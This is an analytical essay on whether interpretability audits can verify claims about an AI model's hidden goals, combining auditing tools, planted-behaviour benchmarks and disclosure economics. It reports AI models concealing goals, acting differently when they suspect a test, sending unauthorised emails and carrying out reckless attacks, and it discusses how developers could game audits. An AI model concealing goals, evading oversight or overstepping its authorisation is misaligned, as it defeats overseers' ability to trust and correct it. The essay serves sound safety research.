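# Can Interpretability Audits Make Claims About an AI's Goals Verifiable?

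## What an audit of an AI's goals examines

A bank may want to use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, to handle customer accounts. The model's developer may tell the bank that the model has no hidden goals, and a regulator may want the same assurance, but neither the bank nor the regulator can easily check the claim. The developer holds the training data, internal test results and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The bank can usually only send the model text and read its replies. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. Even so, the developer can sincerely deny a hidden goal and be wrong, because training shapes a model's behaviour without anyone writing that behaviour down.

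A goal claim is a statement that a model has, or lacks, a given goal. A buyer cannot verify a goal claim just by trying the model and seeing whether it behaves well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever doing so serves those goals. Trials also cover only what the tester thinks to try. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that outside auditors can use to confirm a suspected behaviour within a chosen domain, but it is not designed to list every behaviour a model might have.

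In a safety test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was about to retire it and that he was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a tool that translates the model's internal activity into English. The output included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the translation is right, the test showed how the model acts when it suspects it is being observed, but a buyer wants to know how it acts otherwise. The translation might also be wrong, and no one can check it by observing the model's belief directly.

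An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired goals or hidden behaviours. Many such audits use interpretability, which examines a neural network's weights and internal activity to learn what the network computes. Auditors call a tool white-box if it reads or changes the model's internals, and black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs.

### What counts as a goal

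A working definition of a goal is a disposition to bring about some outcome across many situations, possibly with an internal representation of that outcome that drives the behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether the representation is necessary. Dispositionalists hold that desiring something is just having suitable dispositions across a range of actual and possible circumstances. This view is common enough that one of its opponents calls it the standard theory of desire, according to *AI Wellbeing* (2025). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that representationalists also require an internal state that represents what is desired and plays the right causal role.

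Neither view requires settling whether machines are conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers uses a classic rule of thumb that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he allows that even a thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense.

The two readings can give different answers about the same model. Chalmers uses the example of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Researchers have found a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model is being sycophantic, but a model could be disposed to flatter everyone without representing flattery as an aim, or even having the concept. A model could also represent an action without being disposed to take it. The concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active in a model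 that is representing the instruction *not* to kill humans. Behaviour may also fail to show which representation produced it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask whether any two given goal representations capture the same behaviour. If they do, observing the model's behaviour will not distinguish them.

Arghal and colleagues studied both a model's behaviour and its representations in a deliberately simple setting. They had GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, navigate text mazes one step at a time towards a goal square. One variant contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, though an observer might infer that collecting keys was a second goal.

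The researchers then trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze from its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal, although some of these moves must have been correct by chance, since the model had only four moves to choose from and often more than one was good. The classifier could find the goal square's rough location from a single layer. In preliminary experiments, however, changing activations in a single layer had no effect at the positions the researchers tried, and the model's moves changed only when they altered all layers at once. They could therefore read a representation of the goal's location but could not show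 that this particular representation affected the model's moves.

### What goes into an audit and what comes out

In an audit, an investigator with limited time uses a set of tools and some degree of access to a model to form hypotheses about what the model is disposed to do. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) standardises this process and uses an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. The agent can chat with the target model and use whichever extra tool the researchers are testing. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it must reduce its findings to ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. Another language model then judges whether any of the guesses is correct.

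Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that translations of the model's internal activity repeatedly described the user's first language as "really" Russian, even before the prompt offered any plausible hint of it. This led the team to guess that the training data contained prompts translated into English and paired with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such pairs. A buyer with only a chat window could not have examined the internal activity or searched the training data.

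### The tools

The simplest black-box tool is prompting, in which the auditor asks questions, sets up scenarios and reads the replies. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "The secret is", and lets the model continue, which can draw out text that it would not have started by itself. Auditors can also have the model write the *user's* next message. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When it had to write the user's part, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the hidden favouritism.

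White-box tools rest on the idea that a model trained not to reveal something may still use it in its computations. The oldest common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen property from a model's activations. Chalmers cites a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers could decode the positions of the tiles from the network, and when they altered an encoded tile, its moves changed accordingly. However, a probe needs labelled examples. Othello boards are easy to label, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to label goals without independent information about them.

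With a sparse autoencoder, auditors don't have to choose the property in advance. This auxiliary network is trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the largest version that Anthropic researchers built for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of 34 million entries were active at a time. A person or another model then labels each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. The labels tend to name topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers doubts that the method, as published, captures attitudes such as wanting.

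A steering vector is typically the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. An auditor adds it to the model's activations while the model writes. Sheshadri and colleagues built one from honest and dishonest responses in the hope of making models more forthcoming. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which is a good reason not to take a steered confession literally.

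The last two tools produce ordinary English. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained one on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in guessing the text before or after a given activation. They tested it on models that played the word game Taboo, hinting at a secret word without ever saying it. They gave the oracle a model's activations and asked for the word. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is only weak evidence that it is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) stresses that a concept can be present in the activations even when the oracle can't put it into words.

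A natural-language autoencoder, the tool behind the translations of Claude Opus 4.6, describes a model's activations without the auditor having to ask a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations, but their descriptions also contained invented details. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

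Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction quality as the standard of success. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves note that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires a description to mean anything to a human reader, so they check important findings by other methods.

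Auditors commonly use all of these tools on activations, which exist only while the model is processing a particular text. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dormant ones, which a network would store in its weights. A goal that matters only in rare circumstances may therefore leave little trace in the activations on the prompts an auditor tries. Those activations may still contain some evidence of it, since Karvonen and colleagues' oracle recovered some secrets from activations on text that did not contain them. Access to a model's internals also does not guarantee a better audit. In AuditBench, the best prompting tools outperformed every white-box tool.

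### Planted models

Researchers can check an audit's answer only if they already know the right one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so no one can check an explanation of it directly. Researchers therefore build planted models, which they train to have a known hidden behaviour. They also call these model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs.

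AuditBench contains 56 models with planted behaviours. There are 14 behaviours in all, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a tendency to steer users towards emotional attachment. To plant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictional model had shown it. At first the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a system that conceals something. The researchers therefore used adversarial prompts to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions.

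When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can tell whether an auditor's guess is right and count the correct guesses. This count measures less than a buyer might assume. Many of the 14 behaviours are habits, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, rather than goals. The judge checks only whether a guess describes the behaviour, not whether the auditor found a representation that drives it. Every model in the set also has something to find, so the count doesn't measure how well auditors can answer a buyer's first question, which is whether there is anything to find.

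When researchers have not planted the truth themselves, they need indirect ways to check an audit's findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they varied conditions that ought to affect that belief, for instance by making test scenarios more realistic. As they had predicted, signs of suspicion in the translated activations became rarer. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues instead edit a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. One model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two misleading parameters. This is solid evidence about one mistake on one prompt, whereas a claim that a model has no hidden goals covers every prompt it will ever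 receive.

Suppose the developer hands the buyer a report stating that auditors applied these tools and found no hidden goal. The buyer doesn't know the model's actual goals, so they can't check the finding directly. If the auditors would probably have written the same thing about a model with a hidden goal, the report adds little to the developer's word. If they would have been very unlikely to do so, the report comes closer to what economists call hard information, which is evidence that a seller cannot produce when the claim is false.

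## What disclosure theory requires of proof

Economists define hard information by which sellers can produce it. Suppose a seller knows a fact about a product that buyers can't see. Economists call this fact the seller's type, t. A diamond seller's type might be the weight of the diamond, and an AI developer's type might be whether its model is aligned. Let M(t) be the set of messages that a seller of type t can send. In the standard model, every message has the form "my type is in S", where S is a set of possible types, and a seller can send it only if t is in S.

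Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce. The seller can state that it weighs at least half an ounce, but not that it weighs two ounces. The seller can also say nothing, which amounts to stating that the diamond could have any possible weight. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it, perhaps because he has to demonstrate the product or because the law punishes false advertising.

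In this setup, an AI developer has either an aligned or a misaligned model. Either type of developer can stay silent, but only one with an aligned model can send the message "my model is aligned", so a buyer who receives that message knows it is true.

With cheap talk, M(t) is the same for every t and no message costs anything. A developer's statement on its website that its model has no hidden goals is cheap talk, since any developer could publish the same statement. If buyers paid more for models that came with it, every developer would add it, and buyers would learn nothing from it. Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) cites earlier work on political bargaining in which a politician with a veto can use cheap talk to reveal roughly what they want, though only by sorting their possible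 preferences into at most two groups. This is little help with claims about goals, because developers of aligned and misaligned models both want buyers to believe their model is aligned.

Every type of sender can send a costly signal, but doing so is harder or more expensive for some types than for others. Milgrom's opening example is higher education, which the economist Michael Spence analysed as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. Less talented workers could also get a degree, but they would find it harder. Suppose a precaution costs the developer of an aligned model 10 and the developer of a misaligned model 50. If buyers pay 40 more when a developer has taken the precaution, only the first developer takes it. If they pay 60 more, both do, and buyers can no longer tell them apart. A signal with fixed costs therefore stops distinguishing sellers once the reward for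 sending it is high enough, whereas a larger reward doesn't help a seller who is unable to produce a piece of hard information.

Finance researchers use the term somewhat differently. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to transmit impersonally. They add that its content doesn't depend on how it is collected or by whom. A borrower's income is hard information in this sense, but a loan officer's impression of the borrower's character is not.

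A buyer who wants proof about an AI's goals needs evidence that is hard in both senses, and some evidence is hard in only one. A developer might report that its model answered 10,000 test questions without revealing a hidden goal. Anyone who asked the same questions would get about the same result, but a model that conceals its goals might do just as well. An experienced auditor's hunch may be right far more often than chance, but a buyer would have to trust that auditor.

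Softer evidence can still be useful. In *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information*, Bertomeu and Marinovic compare hard (verified) information with soft information such as forecasts, unaudited statements and press releases. They find that some soft disclosures can contain as much information as hard ones, but that a firm that relies on soft disclosures alone tends to convey bad news.

### How unraveling works

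In 1894, American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, note that this let makers of good devices distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. Once some makers can do this, buyers have reason to suspect the ones who don't. Economists call the resulting process unraveling.

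Suppose there are three equally common kinds of seller, whose products are worth 100, 60 and 20 to buyers. Buyers can't tell the products apart and compete with each other, so they pay what they expect a product to be worth on average. If no seller discloses anything, buyers pay 60 for each product. Sellers whose products are worth 100 can do better by proving their quality. The remaining products are then worth 60 and 20, so buyers pay 40 for each. Now sellers whose products are worth 60 also do better by proving their quality. That leaves only sellers whose products are worth 20, and buyers pay them 20 whether they disclose or not.

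Grossman shows that a buyer can reason through these steps when facing a single seller for the first time, so they don't have to happen one after another in a real market. He imagines a monopolist who sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples and who can't lie about the number inside. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said at least three. If the seller says that there are at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven.

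For the general proof, suppose two sellers of different quality send the same message. The buyer doesn't know which one they face, so they pay a price somewhere between the values of the two products. The better seller could then earn more by stating its exact quality, so sending the shared message was not its best choice. The same argument rules out every case in which sellers of different quality send the same message. Buyers in Grossman's model therefore only need to ask which sellers would have said more if they could, whereas buyers in Spence's model of warranties need to know how warranties and quality are related across the market.

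Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, provided the buyer pays attention. If the buyer plans to ignore every report, the salesman has no reason to make an informative one, and neither can gain by changing their behaviour alone. Milgrom excludes this outcome by requiring the buyer to respond to any report in the buyer's own best interest.

He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data points. The salesman shows the buyer the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, an audit might produce thousands of results, of which a bank's risk officer reads twenty. The officer needs to know how many results there were to tell how selective the developer has been, and so how sceptically to read those twenty.

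### What unraveling assumes

The process starts with the best seller, so it can't start if that seller can't prove its quality. In the example above, buyers would keep paying all three sellers 60. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim might be true, but a patient can't easily verify it, partly because "best" is too vague. A developer whose model has no hidden goals may be in the same position. If no developer can prove this, a bank has no reason to treat a developer's silence as an admission.

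Buyers also need to know that the seller has evidence to disclose. Suppose that half of the sellers of each kind have no evidence. Sellers whose products are worth 100 or 60 disclose if they can. The silent group then consists of sellers of all three kinds who have no evidence, plus those who have evidence that their product is worth 20 and hide it. The silent sellers' products are worth 50 on average, so a seller who knows that its product is worth 20 can get 50 by keeping quiet. Milgrom acknowledges that his model makes an extreme assumption here, which is that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A bank can rarely verify such a statement about a developer's internal tests.

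Disclosure must also be cheap. If it costs 25, the seller whose product is worth 100 still discloses and keeps 75. The seller whose product is worth 60 would keep only 35, so it stays silent and accepts the 40 that buyers pay for an undisclosed product. Interpretability audits may be expensive because they need skilled people and access to the model's weights. If they are, a developer with nothing to hide might still skip one.

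Ali and colleagues list uncertainty about evidence, the cost of disclosure, and buyers too naive to infer anything from silence among the known obstacles to unraveling. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, add that unraveling can fail even when disclosure is free, if a product has several attributes and buyers disagree about how much each one matters. These obstacles are common enough that, according to Dranove and Jin, unraveling often doesn't occur in practice. The model therefore describes what proof could do under good conditions, but it is a poor guide to whether developers will volunteer proof.

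The disclosure model also assumes that sellers know their own type. A diamond seller can weigh the diamond, but a developer may sincerely make a false claim about its AI. For a goal claim, t must therefore stand for a fact about the AI, not the developer's belief about it. Evidence that shows only the developer's sincerity, such as a sworn statement by its chief executive, would not be enough.

Even a seller with perfect proof may have no reason to use it if the buyer sets the terms afterwards. Suppose a developer can serve a bank at a cost of 15, and the bank makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bank will offer just over 15 whether the model is worth 60 or 100 to it, so the developer gains nothing by proving the higher value. Ali and colleagues study a version in which the customer holds the evidence. If a customer proves to a monopolist exactly how much they value a good, the monopolist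 charges that amount and the customer gains nothing from the purchase. They show that, under some further conditions, the outcome in such a market can be almost anywhere between full disclosure and complete silence. This problem is less serious for a developer with many competing customers than for one that must negotiate with a single government agency.

When sellers can't prove the quality of their products, a warranty can sometimes replace proof. In Grossman's model, a product gives the buyer a benefit b₁ if it works and a smaller benefit b₂ if it breaks. A full warranty pays the difference, b₁ − b₂, when the product breaks. If a machine is worth 100 when it works and 20 when it doesn't, the warranty pays 80, so the buyer gets 100 either way and doesn't need to know how likely a breakdown is. Grossman shows that buyers should suspect low quality when a seller offers less than a full warranty.

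A developer could likewise promise to compensate a bank if its model turned out to have a hidden goal, but both sides would have to be able to recognise the event that triggers payment. Dranove and Jin point out that buyers often struggle to trace a failure back to a defect, as when a car's brakes wear out early. Damage from a hidden goal could look like an ordinary mistake, and it could exceed what the developer can pay. Such warranties may help with small, visible failures, but they are a weak substitute for evidence about the model.

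### Evidence that can be wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that a seller either can or cannot prove a claim. An audit of a neural network is less clear-cut, because some misaligned models may pass it and some aligned ones may fail. If a trustworthy auditor signs the result, a developer whose model failed can't show a buyer a pass, so the certificate is hard information about the audit's *result*. What the result reveals about the model depends on p_A, the probability that an aligned model passes the audit, and p_M, the probability that a misaligned model passes it.

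With ideal proof, a misaligned model never passes, so p_M is zero. If p_A and p_M are equal, a pass is no more informative than cheap talk. The false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A, the share of aligned models that fail.

To see what a pass is worth in between, suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, that p_A is 0.8 and that p_M is 0.4. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any actual audit. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned, and 40 of those pass. The other 900 are aligned, and 720 of those pass. There are 760 passes in total, of which 40 belong to misaligned models, or 5.3%. A pass therefore lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 5.3%. In general, if m is the share of models that are misaligned, Bayes' rule gives

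chance of misalignment after a pass = m × p_M / (m × p_M + (1 − m) × p_A).

In the same audit, 240 models fail, and 60 of them are misaligned. A fail thus raises the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to 25%. In the next table, the share of misaligned models stays at 10% and the pass rates vary.

| p_A | p_M | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
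| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.3% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.3% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 36% |

Eliminating false alarms, which raises p_A from 0.8 to 1, barely changes what a buyer can conclude from a pass. Reducing p_M to a tenth of its value cuts the risk that remains after a pass by about nine tenths. Buyers should therefore ask first how often misaligned models pass the audit. Developers will also care about false alarms, which affect whether an aligned model is worth submitting.

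Under Milgrom's general test, an observation is good news if it is more likely when quality is high than when quality is low. It is then good news for every buyer who isn't already certain. For an audit with two outcomes, a pass is therefore good news whenever p_A is greater than p_M, and how good depends on their ratio. In the main example, the odds of misalignment before the audit are 1 to 9. Since p_M is half of p_A, a pass halves the odds to 1 to 18. An audit with p_A = 0.2 and p_M = 0.1 would also halve the odds, though it would fail most aligned models.

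The audit doesn't supply the starting figure of 10%. A regulator who thinks half of all models are misaligned would apply the same pass rates and end up at 33%. The two can agree completely about how good the audit is and still disagree about whether to deploy the model.

### The conditions an audit must meet

An audit result has to meet five conditions before a buyer can use it in this way. First, some possible observation must be able to refute the claim. The message "my type is in S" is informative only if some types lie outside S. If a developer states that its model "has good values", and no behaviour or internal representation would count against this, then every developer can make the same statement. No model could fail an audit of such a claim, so p_A and p_M would both be 1. The claim that a model doesn't favour its developer's own products when giving financial advice is narrower,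 but an auditor could find a counterexample.

Second, competent analysts who examine the same model must reach the same verdict. Grossman's diamond buyer can return the stone if an objective party finds that it weighs less than the seller stated, which works only because any competent party would read the scale the same way. If one analyst sees a hidden goal in a set of activations and another sees a harmless habit, the verdict depends partly on who did the audit, and a developer could look for an analyst who tends to see harmless habits. The audit would also have no single set of pass rates, since each analyst would have their own. Agreement alone is not enough, however, because analysts who passed every model would agree perfectly without distinguishing models that have hidden goals from models that don't.

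Third, the buyer must know both error rates, because if p_M is 0.4, a pass is fairly informative when p_A is 0.8 but uninformative when p_A is also 0.4. AuditBench can help estimate p_M but not p_A, because it has no clean models. Rough estimates may leave the buyer very uncertain. If p_A is 0.8 but the buyer knows only that p_M lies between 0.1 and 0.7, the chance of misalignment after a pass could be anywhere from 1.4% to 8.9%.

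Fourth, the error rates must hold for the model that the buyer is considering. Researchers usually measure them on planted models. Suppose that 40% of planted models pass an audit, but 70% of models that became misaligned by accident during ordinary training would pass. A buyer who relied on the first figure would put the remaining risk at 5.3%, when it was 8.9%. If 80% of the accidentally misaligned models would pass, the buyer would learn nothing from a pass. Testing more planted models would make the 40% figure more precise but would not reveal this error.

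Finally, the seller must not control the result. The definition of hard information assumes that a seller's type limits what it can send, and this fails if the seller can produce a pass regardless of its type. Dranove and Jin describe a similar conflict of interest among stock analysts whose employers underwrite the share offerings the analysts assess. An AI developer may have more ways to influence the outcome than a bank does. It could choose the auditor, decide which tools and internal data the auditor may use, or submit a different version of the model than it sells. It could also train the model until the audit's tools stopped finding anything, or run the audit repeatedly in private and publish only a pass. Each of these can raise p_M without making any model safer.

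## Stating a claim about goals so that it can be refuted

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that could lead the model, consistently and across a wide range of ordinary uses, to commit sabotage with potentially catastrophic results. An auditor could refute this claim by finding, for example, that the model routinely checks for chances to disable its monitoring systems during many unrelated tasks.

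The summary of that report presents the claim as Anthropic's belief, and Anthropic used the same wording in a later report on Claude Mythos Preview. This wording makes the uncertainty clear, but finding a dangerous goal later would not refute a statement about what the company believed at the time.

### What would refute each kind of claim

| Claim | What would refute it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
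| "This model contains objective X" | Nothing in the model passes an agreed test for representing X and acting on it | A search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place |
| "This feature drives behaviour Y" | Y stays the same when researchers change the feature | The model may have a backup, or the change may disturb other things |
| "This model will not do Z in situations of kind K" | One case of Z in a situation of kind K | K may be vague, or too large to test |
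| "This model has no hidden goal" | Any hidden goal | No set of tests covers every goal and every situation |

The claim that a model contains an objective is hard to refute until someone specifies what "contains" means. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property that a probe can detect. The model must use that information, so removing it should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so inserting it when the model processes an input that lacks the property should make the model more likely to treat that input as having the property.

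If a pattern fails any of these tests, it does not represent the property, although another pattern might. In the maze experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, the location of the goal square passed the information test, but the researchers could not show that the model used the representation they found in a single layer. A goal needs a stricter test than a property of the input. An auditor would have to change the represented outcome and see whether the model starts working towards the new one.

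Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, illustrates why the criteria matter. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware" that these actions are transgressive. If "aware" means only that the activations carry this information, probes that do no better than chance would refute the claim. If it means that the information also affects what the model does next, testing the claim requires an intervention.

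A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. They can test whether a feature drives a behaviour by switching it off. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a neuron that responded to whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers later removed the neuron and found that the network could still judge sentiment almost as well. This refutes the claim that the neuron was necessary for judging sentiment, but not the weaker claim that it normally plays some part.

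Claims about why a model acted can be tested in a similar way. During one of its cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. If that belief explained its attacks, the model should have stopped attacking once it no longer held the belief. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and the model still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. This result counts against that explanation, but the model may still have thought it could be in a simulation.

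One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a model will never do Z in situations of kind K. A developer might prefer to claim that Z happens less than once in 1,000 such situations. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an auditor would have a 37% chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 tests, and a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000. These figures assume the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will face. They would be badly wrong for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase. Anthropic accepts that its case against misbehaviour in narrow contexts is weaker than its case against coherent goals, because the narrow case depends more on which scenarios the company tested.

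The claim that a model has no hidden goal is the broadest of the four, and it depends on what counts as a hidden goal. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes overeager, for instance sending unauthorised emails to complete a task. The company attributes this to the simple goal of completing assigned tasks, and sees no sign of a more specific goal that the model would try to hide. That reading is plausible, but a sceptic could call the same pattern an unintended goal. A developer that doesn't specify in advance which patterns would count against the claim can reinterpret each one it finds.

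### Turning a vague claim into a test

Leavitt and Morcos argue that much interpretability research builds intuitions instead of testing hypotheses that could turn out to be false. Their main example is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Researchers found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. A map from one of these methods might therefore highlight a cat's ears even if the network doesn't recognise cats by their ears. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using the network. If auditors relied on such maps, they would pass aligned and misaligned models equally often.

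Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a vague claim testable. They start with the claim that neurons which respond to specific features are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could contradict this claim because "foundation" is too vague. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but confirming it wouldn't show that the neurons matter. A better hypothesis is that removing them makes the network less accurate. In the strongest version, the loss of accuracy is proportional to how selective the neurons are, and the researchers compare it with the loss predicted by a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons.

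The same approach works for a developer who claims that its banking assistant "puts customers first". The developer might add that auditors found no feature for favouring its own savings accounts, but they could have missed one. Finding a feature that represents the developer's accounts wouldn't refute the claim, since an impartial assistant would also need to represent them. A more useful claim is that the assistant doesn't favour the developer's account over a competitor's when both suit the customer equally well.

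An auditor could test this with 10,000 pairs of equally suitable accounts, randomly putting the developer's name on one account in each pair. An impartial assistant should recommend the developer's account about half the time. A biased assistant might do the same if it recognises the test, so the auditor should repeat the test while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. It used steering vectors to inhibit such representations, and ran most of the evaluations behind its argument with and without them.

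| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant doesn't favour the developer's savings account over an equally suitable one, even when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Intervention | Suppress the model's representation of being tested |
| Predicted effect | The assistant still recommends the developer's account about 50% of the time |
| Threshold | 52% of 10,000 pairs |
| Result that counts against the claim | More than 52%, with or without the intervention |
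| Control | The same intervention exposes a planted model that favours the developer's account only when it detects no test |

The control matters because the steering vector might not work. If the vector fails to expose the planted model, a result of 50% on the real assistant is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

The test's reliability also depends on the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, an impartial assistant would almost never exceed 52% by chance, while one that favours the developer's account 53% of the time would exceed 52% in about 98% of audits. With only 400 pairs, about a fifth of impartial assistants would exceed 52% by chance and fail.

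The new claim is much narrower than the original. It doesn't cover mortgages or whether the assistant might leak customer data. A bank would need a separate claim for each harm it cares about, and even a long list would be weaker than the claim that the model has no hidden goal.

### Which methods meet the standard

Mechanistic interpretability looks for causal explanations of how a network produces its outputs. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field, a valid explanation must be falsifiable. It must also be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it and trace a step-by-step causal chain.

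They contrast causal explanations with telic ones, which explain something by its purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". "The model flatters users in order to win their approval" is a telic explanation, as are most everyday statements about goals. To test it mechanistically, an auditor has to translate it into a causal claim, for example that a representation of the user's approval affects which answer the model chooses. Someone who thinks of goals purely as dispositions may reject this translation and test the claim against the model's behaviour instead.

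The definition also leaves out part of what a bank buys, because a product may combine a network with tools, instructions and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explanations of the network alone may not explain how the whole system behaves.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could do more than diagnose known faults. Ordinary benchmarks score a model's outputs, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and one of them may fail in new situations. Interpretability could reveal the difference, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

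Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a translation model. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". No example from the training data can show which, but a sentence about a female doctor could. Similarly, if users in training always approved of correct answers, an auditor trying to tell whether the model aims to please or to be correct would need cases in which users prefer a wrong answer.

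They rate four families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models do meet the falsifiability standard. These networks must first identify concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on those concepts. In one study of knee X-rays, experts corrected the model's judgements about the concepts and its performance improved significantly, as it should if its answers depended on those judgements. However, this method needs experts who can label the relevant concepts, which is much harder for hidden goals than for knee X-rays.

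Sparse autoencoders often fall short. In one case, researchers used them to find a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text. An auditor who had tested the feature only on chats would have trusted its label too much. Lee and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders may be falsifiable but are not reproducible.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more generous and rate sparse autoencoders as falsifiable. The two ratings may concern different claims. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much performance drops. This tests the dictionary as a whole, but not whether an entry labelled "deception" causes deception.

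Falsifiability is also not enough if people can keep adding exceptions to a claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

log(probability of the data if E is true) − complexity of E,

and call it hard to vary if no small edit improves the score. If both terms are in bits, an exception that takes 10 bits to state must make the data more than 1,024 times as likely to be worth adding. This also restrains accusers. Someone who responds to every clean test by claiming that the model hides its goal from that test, too, is making the accusation more complicated without predicting anything new.

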